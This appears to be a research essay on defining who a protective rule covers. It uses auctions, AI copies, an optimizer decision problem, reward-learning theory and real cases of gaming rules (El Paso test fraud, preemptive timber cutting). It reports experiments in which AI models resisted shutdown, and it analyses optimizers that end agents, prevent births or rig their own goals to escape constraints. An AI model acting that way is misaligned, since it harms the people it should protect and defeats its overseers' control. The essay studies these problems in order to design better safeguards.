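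Their main target was the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. It gives the goods to the combination of bidders with the highest total bid, and charges each winner the loss that her presence causes the others. If every bidder uses only one name, bidding honestly is in each bidder's interest, and the outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off.

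A second name can spoil this. Suppose two hours of computer time are for sale. Ben would pay 8 for both hours but nothing for just one, while Ann values each hour at 6.

- Under one name, Ann bids 12 for the pair and wins. Without her Ben would have gained 8, so she pays 8.
- Under two names, each bids 6 for one hour. Take away either name and the best remaining outcome is worth 8, but the other name already gets 6 of that, so each pays 2. Ann gets both hours for 4.
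- If each hour is worth only 3 to Ann, Ben ought to win. But if her two names bid 8 each, they get both hours and pay nothing.

Yokoo and colleagues prove that VCG is not false-name-proof, and that no false-name-proof combinatorial auction is always Pareto efficient. They also show that VCG is safe if the surplus is concave over bidders, which roughly means that an extra bidder adds less to the total value the more bidders there already are. The example violates this condition. With honest bids, Ann's second name adds nothing to the total if only Ben is there, but it adds 4 if her first name is there too.

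*Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) describes a protocol called LDS in which bidders gain nothing by using false names. LDS does not guarantee efficiency, but in simulations it did better than always selling everything as one bundle. Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues assume some efficiency must be sacrificed and ask how much value the auction must lose in the worst case.

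Voting is harder to protect. If voters may have any preferences, every false-name-proof rule is constant, meaning it gives the same result whatever the votes, according to *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025). The paper also reports a more positive theorem by Fioravanti and Massó, which applies when a group chooses which of several objects to select and voters' preferences are restricted. In that setting, the rules that resist both false names and dishonest voting, and can produce any possible outcome, are those in which each object needs either at least one vote or every vote to be chosen.

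These extremes are the only thresholds at which copying herself gives Ann no extra power. If one vote is enough, she already has it. If every vote is needed, her single "no" already blocks the outcome. With any threshold in between, she can make enough copies to reach it. A boundary constraint requires unanimity, since an agent's refusal closes her boundary however many others would allow the intrusion, so Ann's copies cannot outvote Ben about Ben's own memory. This is a strong reason to limit a constraint to protections of this kind and leave votes and resources to other rules.

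The theorems apply to Ann only if her copies act like false names for a single bidder, who benefits from whatever any of them wins. Arbel and colleagues distinguish goals that any copy can fulfil, such as that users get help, from indexical goals, such as that *I* help them. Copies with the first kind of goal behave much like false names, but copies with indexical goals may compete with one another for the 910 units, and Ann gains nothing for herself by making them.

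Real systems may be of either kind. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which Palisade Research told AI models that a computer held their only copy and that they would never run again if it shut down. Models that already resisted shutdown then resisted more, which Arbel and colleagues take as evidence that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. This evidence is weak, because the message also told the models that the shutdown was permanent.

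A false name also has no moral claim of its own, so cancelling an e-mail address harms nobody, but Ann-2 may be as much a subject as Ann-1. Bostrom and Shulman, who offer all their propositions tentatively, suggest that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one, and that two beings who differ only in how they came into existence have the same moral status. In their view, equal status does not mean equal treatment in every respect. For example, a state might limit the political power of copies that someone mass-produced illegally, to remove the incentive to make them.

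Two identical runs could count as one mind only while both receive the same inputs. If they do count as one, copying would not increase the number of minds, and switching off one run would end nobody. But once an optimizer breaks into Ann-1 and not Ann-2, the runs differ, so Ann-1 is a separate victim as soon as the breach happens.

### What should the unit be?

Arbel and colleagues want to count AI agents so that the law can hold the right one liable when something goes wrong. They separate "thin" identity, which ties an AI's action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which picks out a lasting agent with coherent goals. Thick identity is hard to establish for programs because an engineer may copy only a model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the weights and instructions, or the whole conversation so far as well. Models from several companies may also work together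 on one task.

Under their proposal, a human would own a registered "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AIs would run. The A-corp could own property, make contracts and be sued. It would act only through a secret digital key, and whoever held the key could give subordinate AIs limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. Anything an AI did with those permissions would legally be the A-corp's act, so nobody would have to decide whether seventeen copies are one agent or seventeen.

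Arbel and colleagues expect each A-corp to become a coherent agent over time. A keyholder may lose the assets if it shares control with an AI whose goals differ, so it has a reason to share control only with AIs that want the same things. A-corps that get this wrong run out of money and computing power. Copying brings no new wealth, because a copy has to live on the A-corp's existing assets. This is the fourth row of the table, where the original divides one share with her copies. Bostrom and Shulman similarly suggest that related AI instances might share collective rights.

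Arbel and colleagues argue that an agent would be deterred from registering a new A-corp for every copy because registration and capital cost money and splitting up would hamper the A-corp's own work. That is plausible if a new A-corp brings no entitlement. But if a legislature gave each A-corp an equal vote or income, the earlier arithmetic would apply again, and an ordinary registration fee would be far too small to deter splitting.

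The A-corp would be a poor choice of unit for a boundary constraint. Arbel and colleagues say that if a developer shuts down one instance while its A-corp persists, no shutdown has occurred from the A-corp's perspective. An optimizer could therefore breach or delete every AI inside the A-corp in turn, replace each one, and leave the protected entity intact. This is the some-counterpart gap again. Arbel and colleagues do not claim that the A-corp would suit this purpose, since their account deliberately sets aside whether AIs are conscious or matter morally.

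It is sensible to use two units. The ban on intrusion should apply to each running agent, because that requires no theory of who is whose copy. Votes and shares of a fixed total should go to a registered owner or to a family of copies, so that nobody gains by making copies. The drawback of this second rule grows with time. Forty years after the copying, the ninety-one Anns may have different work, friends and opinions, yet each still has about a ninetieth of Ben's vote. The drafter could give a copy a full vote once she has diverged from the others, but then Ann could still get a majority by copying herself and waiting.

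## Which reading can an optimizer exploit?

Ann can enlarge the protected set by copying herself, and an optimizer can shrink it by ending agents or preventing new ones from coming into existence. It has a reason to do so whenever a protected agent is in its way. A small decision problem shows how much the optimizer can gain by doing this under each reading.

### Three plots of land

Ann and Ben each live on a plot of land. Dee does not exist yet but will soon be born on a third plot. The optimizer gains 10 from each plot it uses.

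In the next period the optimizer can seize plots, but seizing one with a protected agent on it is a breach. Before then, it can kill Ann or Ben at a cost of 2 each, or prevent Dee's birth at a cost of 1. It can prevent the birth without crossing anyone's boundary, for example by raising rents until Dee's parents give up on having a child. The rule is already in force, so a snapshot lists Ann and Ben.

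Suppose that ending an agent is not a breach. Under the snapshot, the optimizer loses 4 by ending Ann and Ben, then takes their empty plots, for a net gain of 16. Dee is not on the list, so the optimizer waits for her to be born and seizes her plot with her on it, which brings the total to 26. Under tracking, the optimizer gains the same 16 from Ann and Ben. Dee would be protected once she was born, so it loses 1 by preventing the birth and takes the third plot empty, for a total of 25.

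If ending an agent is a breach, Ann and Ben are safe under both readings. The optimizer can still take the third plot, for a gain of 10 under the snapshot and 9 under tracking.

| Is ending a breach? | Snapshot | Tracking | Tracking that also bars prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 26 | 25 | 16 |
| Yes | 10 | 9 | 0 |

Adding a ban on prevention to the snapshot would change nothing, because the optimizer can seize Dee's plot without preventing her birth.

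Defining "breach" to include ending an agent lowers the optimizer's gain by 16 under either reading, while replacing the snapshot with tracking lowers it by 1. So, at least for limiting that gain, a clear definition of "breach" matters more than the choice between a fixed list and a description.

The choice of reading matters much more to Dee. The optimizer breaches her boundary under the snapshot reading, whereas she is never born under the tracking reading. If nobody is wronged by never existing, she has no complaint under tracking, although her parents may have one. But an optimizer that prevented every birth would eventually satisfy the tracking rule because there would be no one left to protect.

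### Other costs and more newcomers

Let each plot be worth w, and let ending an agent cost e and preventing a birth cost p, with neither cost above w. If n agents are present at the start and m are on their way, then:

- making ending a breach reduces the optimizer's gain by n(w − e);
- replacing the snapshot with tracking reduces it by mp.

With the original figures, these come to 2 × 8 = 16 and 1 × 1 = 1. The comparison holds for a wide range of costs. Ending would have to cost 9.50 for the two reductions to be equal. If ending costs 10 or more, it is never worthwhile, so counting it as a breach doesn't change the gain. If prevention costs 10 or more, it is never worthwhile either, and under tracking Dee is born and keeps her plot without any ban on prevention. Even then, the choice of reading is worth only 10 to the optimizer, still less than 16.

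At the other extreme, blocking the creation of a software agent may take almost no resources. The optimizer then gains nearly the same amount under either reading, but what happens to Dee still depends entirely on which one is in force.

The comparison is more sensitive to numbers. With seventeen newcomers instead of one, replacing the snapshot with tracking costs the optimizer 17, which is more than the 16 it loses when ending becomes a breach. If prevention costs 5, four newcomers are enough. Over several generations newcomers will far outnumber the agents who were there at the start, so the choice of reading can become the more important one for a rule that lasts that long. (This assumes that the optimizer cannot end newcomers after they are born. If it can, it will use whichever method is cheaper, and the status of ending matters more again.)

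### Learning what to want

The optimizer in this problem spends up to 5 on ending and prevention, and gains only a looser rule. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies similar behaviour in an agent that learns its reward function (the formula that scores its results) while it is already trying to score well. Such an agent may try to influence what it learns.

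In their running example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whichever goal the parent names. A banker's reward is 10 and a doctor's is 1.

- If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses its own goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process *riggable*.
- If the parents agree, and the child just doesn't know on what, then asking either one reveals a fact that the child cannot change. This process is *uninfluenceable*, since the goal depends only on how the world already is.
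- If each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other, the chance of "banker" is one half whomever the child asks. The process is *unriggable*, because no choice shifts the expected result. But the child can still influence it, because when the parents disagree, the answer depends on which of them the child asked.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is rich enough, an unriggable process is equivalent in expectation to an uninfluenceable one.

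Riggable processes can lead to behaviour that is bad by every standard the agent might adopt. If asking the mother takes 1 point off the child's score, the child still asks her, because a banker's 9 beats a doctor's 1. Yet losing that point makes the child worse off whichever career is right. An agent may also refuse to learn. In one experiment on a small grid, money worth 10 lay in one direction and a stethoscope worth 1 in the other, and both parents would have said "doctor". The agent went straight for the money without asking either parent, because it would then remain undecided between the two goals and could expect half the money's value. It scored 4.9 by its own reckoning but −0.1 by the correct standard.

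Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the remedy with an envelope. An agent told to maximize the reward written in an envelope an hour ago cannot influence its goal. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own reward and put it inside. If it refers to what the envelope *would have* contained in an hour had nobody turned the agent on, the agent again cannot influence its goal, because nothing it writes changes what would have happened without it.

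### Influence over who is protected

The three envelopes correspond to three ways of choosing a protected set. A snapshot is like the envelope from an hour ago, and tracking is like the one that someone will fill an hour from now. The third way would be to list the agents who would have existed without the optimizer.

An optimizer can change who is on a snapshot's list only before the snapshot's date. Suppose people announce today that a snapshot will take effect in the next period, after Dee is due to be born, and nothing forbids ending agents in the meantime. The optimizer ends Ann and Ben and prevents Dee's birth, so the list is empty when the rule takes effect. It gains 25, the same as under tracking. If it must not end anyone in the meantime, it gains 9, which is also the same as under tracking. A drafter who replaces the list at regular intervals gives the optimizer a new date to prepare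 for each time.

Under tracking, the optimizer can keep manipulating membership for as long as the rule is in force. For example, if the rule covers only agents that the optimizer has identified, the optimizer has a reason not to check whether anybody is inside a building it wants to demolish, much like the agent that refused to ask. The rule should therefore cover whoever is there, identified or not, and require the optimizer to be cautious when somebody is probably inside.

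Making membership unriggable would not be enough. Suppose that a spring will appear on one of two plots, each equally likely, and that Dee's parents plan to build beside it. The plot with the spring is worth 10 to the optimizer, and the dry plot is worth nothing. If the optimizer gets them to build on the dry plot instead, each plot still has an even chance of being off limits, but the optimizer always loses the worthless one. Armstrong and colleagues give a similar example in which an agent reverses its goal in chess because losing on purpose is easier than winning. According to *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, such cases generally become riggable if the agent can gain extra information. An optimizer that finds out early where the spring will be can choose which plot to put off limits, so the chances are no longer even.

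The analogy between learning a goal and fixing a protected set also fails in two places. First, an optimizer that cannot influence who is on a list may still be able to make it protect no one by ending the agents on it. The optimizer cannot influence the snapshot's membership once it is issued, yet the snapshot allows the largest gain in the table. After the optimizer ends Ann, her name stays on the list, but the rule no longer forbids anything on her plot.

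Second, an optimizer's influence over which agents are protected is sometimes harmless. If the optimizer runs a fertility clinic, some people will exist only because of what it did. They need protection as much as anyone else, but a rule that ignored every agent whose existence the optimizer had influenced would exclude them. A tracking rule therefore has to let the optimizer's actions change who is protected, at least when those actions add people.

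Related problems arise for systems that can change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight notions of alignment and finds that each may either allow undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes that alignment is underdetermined until someone decides which of the changing preferences count.

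### A fixed list inside a goal

An optimizer can gain by emptying a snapshot because the snapshot is a constraint. The same list has a different effect inside a goal, as a recent proposal shows. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, design an objective that rewards an AI system for keeping people able to pursue many possible goals. They measure each person's power in bits, so someone who can be sure of reaching any one of four goals has 2 bits. The total for a population at one moment is

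P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where I is a person's power, the sum runs over a given set of humans, and ξ sets how much extra weight the weakest people get. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give a total of 1.

The set of humans is fixed in their model. Suppose Ben dies and a dead person has 0 bits, the lowest value the formula allows. If he stays in the sum, the total falls from 1 to about −0.32, so the system has a strong reason to keep him alive. But if someone changed the set to include only the living, his death would raise the total from 1 to 2. If Dee were born with 2 bits, the total would fall from 1 to about 0.42. Every additional person with finite power lowers the total, so a version that tracked the living would reward both killing people and preventing births.

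Under this goal, the fixed list protects its members from being ended, while the moving description endangers them. The fixed list still gives Dee no weight. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that problems of population ethics and of identifying who counts as human are likely to arise in very large applications.

### Judging each act by who existed when it was done

One possible repair to a boundary constraint is to judge every act by the agents who exist when it occurs. Ann exists when the optimizer ends her, so the fact that her plot was empty when the optimizer moved in is no defense. If the constraint also defines ending an agent as a breach, it protects Ann and Ben, and it protects Dee from anything the optimizer does after her birth.

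The repaired rule doesn't protect Dee from a timer. Before she is born, the optimizer could build a machine that will automatically seize the third plot in the next period. The rule permits this, as it would permit burying the canister, because nobody lives on the plot when the optimizer sets the timer. If the timer costs 0.50, the optimizer gains 9.50, compared with 9 from preventing the birth. The repair has therefore given it a reason to let Dee be born and then breach her boundary.

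Research on side effects ran into the same difficulty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) studies penalties for agents that disrupt their surroundings while doing a task. One version compares the state of the world after each action with the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at that step. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole at the first comparison. By the time it falls off and breaks, the comparison state also contains a broken vase, so the agent is never penalized. The paper's solution is to simulate both futures and compare them at each step.

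A similar solution for a boundary constraint is to cover everyone who exists either when the optimizer acts or when the effects arrive. This rules out the timer, but the optimizer can still gain 9 by preventing Dee's birth, because she then exists at neither time.

### Caused endings and natural deaths

Another repair is to count an ending as a breach if the optimizer caused it, but not if the agent died naturally. This depends on what counts as causing a death. Suppose Ann is ill and will die tonight, and the optimizer kills her this morning. Her plot would have been empty by the next period anyway, so there is no breach if the test is only whether she would otherwise have been alive by then. Philosophers call this preemption. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) argues that such cases defeat any account of harm based on a simple comparison with what would otherwise have happened, and that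 formal definitions of causation handle them well.

A case involving medicine is a harder counterexample. Suppose Ann and Ben both depend on a drug that only the optimizer makes, and the optimizer earns 3 from each of them. If it stops production, both die of their illness. It loses 6 in sales but gains two plots worth 20 in total. With the 9 it gets from preventing Dee's birth, it makes 23, nearly as much as it would if ending were not a breach.

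If the drafter counts every omission as a cause, then every death the optimizer could have postponed is a breach, and the constraint becomes a duty to keep everyone alive as long as possible. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) suggests a middle course. Alice does not harm Bob by not giving him golf clubs, because she had no obligation to give him any and the natural default is that she doesn't. A drafter could likewise make continued supply of the drug the default, so that stopping it would count as causing the deaths. But an optimizer that foresees this has a reason never to start making the drug.

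The repair can also forbid too much. Retiming a city's traffic lights will change who dies in accidents, even if fewer people die. If each of those deaths counts as an ending that the optimizer caused, a powerful optimizer can hardly do anything. The drafter therefore needs a limit, such as counting only deaths that the optimizer could foresee for a particular person. An optimizer may then prefer methods whose victims it cannot identify in advance.

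The rule must also specify whose account of causes it uses. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines a version of causal harm relative to an AI system's own internal model. A rule based on that definition would not count any death the optimizer caused through a mechanism missing from its model.

### Comparing with a world without the optimizer

The suggestion in the third envelope is to compare what happens with what would have happened if nobody had turned the optimizer on. Dee would have been born in that world, so she goes on the list, and nothing the optimizer does can remove her from it.

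This doesn't help her much if the rule only forbids breaching the boundaries of people on the list. The optimizer can still prevent Dee's birth, so that she never has a boundary to breach, and it still gains 9. The list also goes out of date, because the optimizer's acts affect who is born. After a century, the list would consist almost entirely of people who were never born, so the rule would protect hardly any actual people.

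The drafter could instead apply the comparison to the plots, and forbid the optimizer to take any plot that would have been occupied without the optimizer. All three plots are then off limits, and the gain falls to 0 even if ending is not a breach. But suppose the optimizer irrigates a desert and a thousand people settle there. The desert would have stayed empty without the optimizer, so the rule lets it seize every home there.

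Comparing outcomes with what would have happened without the optimizer can even encourage it to do harm. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. An optimizer could similarly cure Ann of a fatal disease for a fee, then kill her and take her plot, because she would have died without its help.

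Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing *at that step*, given everything that has happened so far. The settlers are in their town and Ann has recovered, so an attack on any of them now counts as a change. Preventing Dee's birth also counts, provided the comparison extends far enough into the future. Preemption remains a problem, because if a rival is about to kill Ann, she would also die if the agent did nothing.

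It is also unclear what "doing nothing" means for an optimizer that runs a hospital. In Krakovna and colleagues' model, it has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. If switching it off would stop the ventilators, patients die in the baseline world, so letting them die counts as no change. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes an alternative that Kosoy proposed in 2021, in which the baseline is an agent that always hands the decision to a human. The human would presumably keep the ventilators running.

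Whoever picks the default action can weaken the rule, so they should have to pick it in advance. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which describes a way to price the side effects of AI agents' actions, writes the default into the contract, so the operator cannot see the charge first and then choose the default that makes it smallest.

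Even with a good default, the comparison may be hard to compute. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) notes that existing measures of impact apply only to relatively simple environments such as grid worlds, partly because they require the agent's surroundings to be observable. Later work such as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the penalty's strength during operation and gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur, but someone still has to decide whether a birth that didn't happen counts as a violation.

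The counterfactual becomes less reliable the longer the optimizer runs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes asking an AI system for predictions on the assumption that its answer has no influence on the world, for instance because someone deletes it immediately. It warns that if the imagined scenario is inconsistent with the system's training data, any probability may appear valid. Imagining one deleted answer is much easier than working out who would be living on the third plot if an optimizer that has run the economy for thirty years had never existed.

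### Taking away the reward for prevention

In the original problem, the optimizer's gain falls to 0 only if the rule forbids preventing births as well as ending lives. But forbidding every act that prevents a birth would rule out nearly everything.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) suggests a narrower approach, which sets apart a "delicate" part of the world that an agent should have no incentive to control. In training, an action is scored only by the effects that do not pass through that part, which is treated as developing as it would under a default action.

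A drafter could treat the population as delicate, so that the optimizer's plans are scored as if Dee were born as expected, whatever the optimizer did to her parents. Preventing her birth would then lower a plan's score by 1 and bring no gain, so the optimizer would have no reason to do it.

This removes only the incentive. If raising rents across the city earns the optimizer 5 for unrelated reasons, it will still raise them, and Dee's parents may still decide not to have her.

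## Have people and algorithms changed who is counted in order to satisfy a rule?

An optimizer that prevents a birth to have one fewer boundary to respect is still hypothetical, but people have done comparable things under ordinary rules. San Francisco landlords evicted protected tenants, and American utilities kept exempt power plants running for decades. There is more detailed evidence of how officials in a Texas school district and forest owners in North Carolina changed who or what a rule applied to. Two machine-learning studies found that software can change its own user population even when nobody intends it to.

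### The tenth grade in El Paso

Federal law required Texas to judge its high schools each year on reading and mathematics tests, which the state gave in the tenth grade. According to the U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General's *El Paso Independent School District's Compliance With the Accountability and Academic Assessment* (2013), at least 95% of the pupils enrolled on test day had to take the test, and enough of them had to pass. Large groups, such as pupils with limited English, had to meet the same standards separately. A school that kept missing its targets faced stricter measures each year and could eventually lose most of its staff. El Paso's superintendent, Lorenzo Garcia, also had a contract that paid him bonuses for good results.

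Suppose a school has 100 tenth graders, of whom 60 would pass a test. If the 20 weakest stay home on test day, the pass rate rises from 60% to 75%, but the school misses its target because only 80% of pupils took the test, below the required 95%. If the school instead moves those 20 out of the tenth grade beforehand, the pass rate is still 75%, but participation is 100%, which satisfies the 95% rule.

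Garcia admitted to using the second method starting in 2006. He had staff place all transfer pupils from Mexico in the ninth grade, regardless of their credits, and change passing grades to failing ones. Credit-recovery courses later helped the held-back pupils graduate on time. AP's *Ex-El Paso schools leader Lorenzo Garcia sent to halfway house* (2014) adds that he used a preliminary test to find the pupils likely to fail. Most of them were immigrants from Mexico who knew little English, and officials told some to drop out and look for an education elsewhere, according to Education Week (2013).

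At Bowie High School, 381 pupils started ninth grade in autumn 2007. KVIA's *Judge declares mistrial in EPISD cheating scandal trial* summarizes an outside audit, which found that only 168 sophomores took the test in spring 2009 and that the school had held back 72 pupils and moved 28 into the eleventh grade. Bowie had missed its targets six years in a row before meeting them that year and the next, which released it from sanctions. It missed them again in 2010–11.

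Some pupils leave any school for ordinary reasons, so the number of missing pupils alone doesn't measure the fraud. The federal auditors also looked at Coronado High School, which was in the same district but not under sanctions. For each school, they took 200 pupils who had started ninth grade in 2007–08 and checked why some never took the tenth-grade test.

| Reason for not taking the test | Bowie | Coronado |
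|---|---|---|
| Withdrew from the school | 50 | 37 |
| Went from ninth grade to eleventh | 29 | 3 |
| Other | 5 | 4 |
| Total, out of 200 | 84 | 44 |

The large difference is in the second row. By the start of the spring 2009 term, 26 of the Bowie pupils who skipped the tenth grade had already earned enough credits to be in it, and they would have taken the test if the school had promoted them promptly. The comparison is rough, because the two schools had different pupils and the auditors found some of the same practices at Coronado.

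Intent was harder to establish than the number of missing pupils. In autumn 2010 the state education agency twice found insufficient evidence, after reviews that relied on data from the district. An internal auditor found that staff had moved 24 pupils from ninth grade to eleventh without enough credits, but found no evidence that they had done it to affect the ratings. The computer system kept no record of who had changed a pupil's grade level. Other districts near the border, including McAllen, also kept transfer pupils from Mexico out of the tenth grade. The Texas Observer's *El Paso ISD-Style Cheating Concerns Spread to More Border School Districts* calls McAllen's policy "less insidious" than Garcia's scheme. A cautious school might reasonably place a child who has just changed languages in a lower grade, and the test figures would look much the same as under a deliberate scheme.

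Garcia pleaded guilty in June 2012 to this fraud and to another over a $450,000 contract, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. Another former administrator, Myrna Gamboa, pleaded guilty in 2014 to conspiring with him and received five years' probation. A later trial of other administrators ended in a mistrial in 2017 because prosecutors had not handed over documents. In 2019, three administrators withdrew their guilty pleas in exchange for deferred prosecution, and two more entered diversion programmes, according to *Statement by U.S. Attorney John F. Bash Re* (2019) from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Texas. All five would have their charges dismissed if they met the conditions, which would last six months according to KVIA's *Charges to be dropped against former El Paso school administrators*.

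The rule "Every tenth grader takes the test" applies to whoever fits a description, and the people bound by the rule decided who fit it. State officials defended part of the result because they read the law as requiring the tenth-grade test only of pupils in the tenth grade. A tracking specification would have the same weakness if the optimizer, or anyone who answers to it, decided what counts as an agent.

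### An autumn date and a fixed cohort

Fixing an enrolment date is one way school accountability rules have tried to make it harder to manipulate which pupils are counted. Texas calculated a school's pass rate only from pupils who were enrolled on a "snapshot" day in the autumn and were still there on the day of the test, so a pupil who arrived a month before the test did not affect the school's rate.

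A pupil must be present on both dates to count, so despite its name this isn't a snapshot specification, and the group can only shrink. The pass rate excludes a weak pupil who leaves in January or arrives in November, so it gives the school no reason to teach either of them. The date also did not prevent El Paso's method, because the two emails with instructions to keep certain pupils in the ninth grade went out to schools in August 2008, before the autumn count.

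A true snapshot would keep everyone on the autumn list in the denominator. The school that got rid of its 20 weakest pupils would then score 60 out of 100 instead of 60 out of 80, so it would gain nothing. But it would also be held responsible for a pupil whose family had moved to another state.

The adjusted cohort graduation rate is a compromise between a fixed list and a moving description. The cohort starts as the pupils who enter ninth grade for the first time in a given year. Pupils who transfer in are added, and those who leave for an approved reason are removed. The rate is the share of the resulting cohort that graduates on time. Federal regulations of 2008 allow a school to remove a pupil only if it confirms in writing that the pupil has transferred to another school, emigrated or died. Anyone who repeats a year, takes an equivalency course or leaves for another reason stays in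 the cohort.

The remaining way to cheat is to misreport why a pupil left. If 70 pupils out of 100 graduate, the graduation rate is 70%, but if the school records ten of the dropouts as transfers, the rate becomes 70 out of 90, or about 78%. The U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General examined the files of 70 withdrawn pupils from each of the two El Paso schools and found missing documents or reporting errors in 22 files at Bowie and 12 at Coronado. The registrars could not explain the gaps, but a missing form doesn't show that the pupil had dropped out.

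The rules require the least proof when a pupil emigrates. A transfer requires official papers, such as a request for records from the new school. For a pupil who leaves the country, a written note of a conversation with a parent is enough, because papers from abroad may be impossible to get. In the auditors' sample, 32 of the 50 pupils who withdrew from Bowie had supposedly gone back to their home country, which is the hardest reason for withdrawal to check.

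A school can also act before a pupil joins the cohort or after the pupil should have left it. Prosecutors accused El Paso administrators of discouraging at-risk pupils from registering at all, and of fraudulently awarding credits so that more pupils would graduate. Fixing the cohort does not prevent either practice. The useful part of the cohort rule for a boundary constraint is its burden of proof. Ann would stay on the list unless someone other than the optimizer could document that she had left it in an approved way. It would also help to make the evidence hardest to produce for the exits that the optimizer would benefit most from claiming.

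### Cutting the pines before the woodpeckers arrive

The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines in the southern United States. The Endangered Species Act forbids killing a listed animal, and federal officials and the courts have read this as also forbidding damage to the habitat it uses. But an owner whose land suits the bird may cut down every tree as long as no woodpecker has moved in. The owner is in the same position as the optimizer that wanted Dee's plot under tracking. A 1996 builders' guide openly recommended clearing the trees before the birds arrive and called this the "scorched earth" technique.

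Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*, start with an owner who can cut now or wait until the timber is at its best. Let q be the chance that woodpeckers settle on the land and officials notice. Cutting early pays if

q × (value of the mature timber − value of the land's other uses) > cost of cutting too soon

For example, suppose the mature timber is worth $100,000, the owner of a plot with woodpeckers could still earn $20,000 from hunting and from selling pine straw, and cutting early costs $8,000. The owner should cut early if q is above 10%.

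To test this, Lueck and Michael used government surveys of 1,199 randomly chosen private forest plots in North Carolina from 1984–85 and 1989–90. They counted the known woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot, and controlled for the age and species of the trees, the quality of the site and the type of owner. The estimated chance that an owner would cut a 50-year-old stand in that period was 44.1% with no colonies within 15 miles and 50.9% with 171 colonies, the average in the counties with the most woodpeckers. Going from seven colonies to 171 also lowered the age at which trees were cut by about 3.3 years. Lueck and Michael think it more likely that a few owners made large changes than that all owners made small ones. One landowner, Ben Cone, began cutting his trees when they were 40 years old instead of 80.

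Early cutting removed an estimated 5,100 to 15,100 acres of suitable pine in the southern coastal plain, enough for 25 to 76 colonies under ideal conditions. The whole Sandhills region had 371 colonies in 1990.

The effect was statistically significant for colonies within 10 and 15 miles but not within 5. Lueck and Michael suggest that some of the closest plots already had woodpeckers, so the law stopped their owners from cutting. A more serious weakness is that the highest woodpecker counts come from one small region. If owners there cut earlier for a local reason the study didn't control for, the earlier cutting would appear in the estimates as an effect of the woodpeckers.

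Other studies partly support this. Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* found that owners near known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut timber and to clear the whole stand. Michael's earlier *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (1998) found this response among timber companies but not among other private owners. *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) found that owners of habitat land developed it about a year sooner.

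The effect also seems to have faded. *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2004) found little evidence of early cutting in the 1990s. During that decade the government roughly halved the acreage an owner had to preserve for each colony, and in 1995 it introduced the Safe Harbor programme. Either change could have reduced the incentive to cut early, but the decline doesn't show which one did.

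Safe Harbor works much like a snapshot. Officials count the woodpeckers on the land when an owner joins, and the owner promises to maintain at least that number. If more arrive, the owner may cut down their nesting trees after giving 60 days' notice, so that officials can try to move the birds, according to News From The States. An owner in the programme no longer has a reason to keep newcomers away, but the newcomers have no lasting protection. The programme protects a number of woodpeckers rather than particular birds, so one can replace another. Dee's plot involved the same trade-off between tracking and a snapshot. Safe Harbor also depends on a strict underlying rule. One critic told News From The States that owners would have no reason to join if the government stopped treating habitat destruction as harm.

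More recent research concerns construction rather than timber, and its results conflict. Frank, Auffhammer and colleagues, in *The Cost of Species Protection*, found no evidence that the Act affected construction permits, and concluded that very few parcels of land could have been harmed. Marginal Revolution's *The Endangered Species Act Reduces Housing* (2026) describes a newer paper that compares areas where a species might live with control areas. Permits fell in the possible habitat of the northern long-eared bat after it was listed, and in that of the peregrine falcon they caught up with the control areas after it was delisted. Neither result rules out early timber cutting in the 1980s. A drop in permits after a listing may only mean that the restriction works, and any rush to act before the restriction would appear in earlier figures.

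North Carolina also provides a clearer case of a rush to beat a date. When its regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands in 1999, landowners developed 15 to 20 times the usual yearly amount within a few months. But the woodpecker evidence suggests that such an incentive is not enough without control of the land. In the national forests of the Pacific Northwest, where timber companies wanted the trees but did not control the land, Lueck and Michael found that the Act led to less cutting. Denying control of the protected set to whoever profits from a breach may work better than rewording the rule, although a single optimizer often has both the control and the profit.

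### Users who give up and leave

The owners and the school officials acted deliberately, but a group can also disappear from the count unintentionally, because a system serves it badly. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. Engineers usually train a model to minimize its average error across the people who use it. A small group has little effect on that average, so the model serves it worse and more of its members leave. The group then has even less effect when the engineers retrain the model.

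A made-up example shows how this can look like progress. A system has one dial, which runs from 0 to 1. The ideal setting is 1 for 900 majority users and 0 for 100 minority users, and each user's error is the square of the distance from their ideal setting. In each round, engineers choose the setting with the lowest average error among current users, which equals the majority's share of those users. Each user then leaves with a probability equal to half their error, and no new users join.

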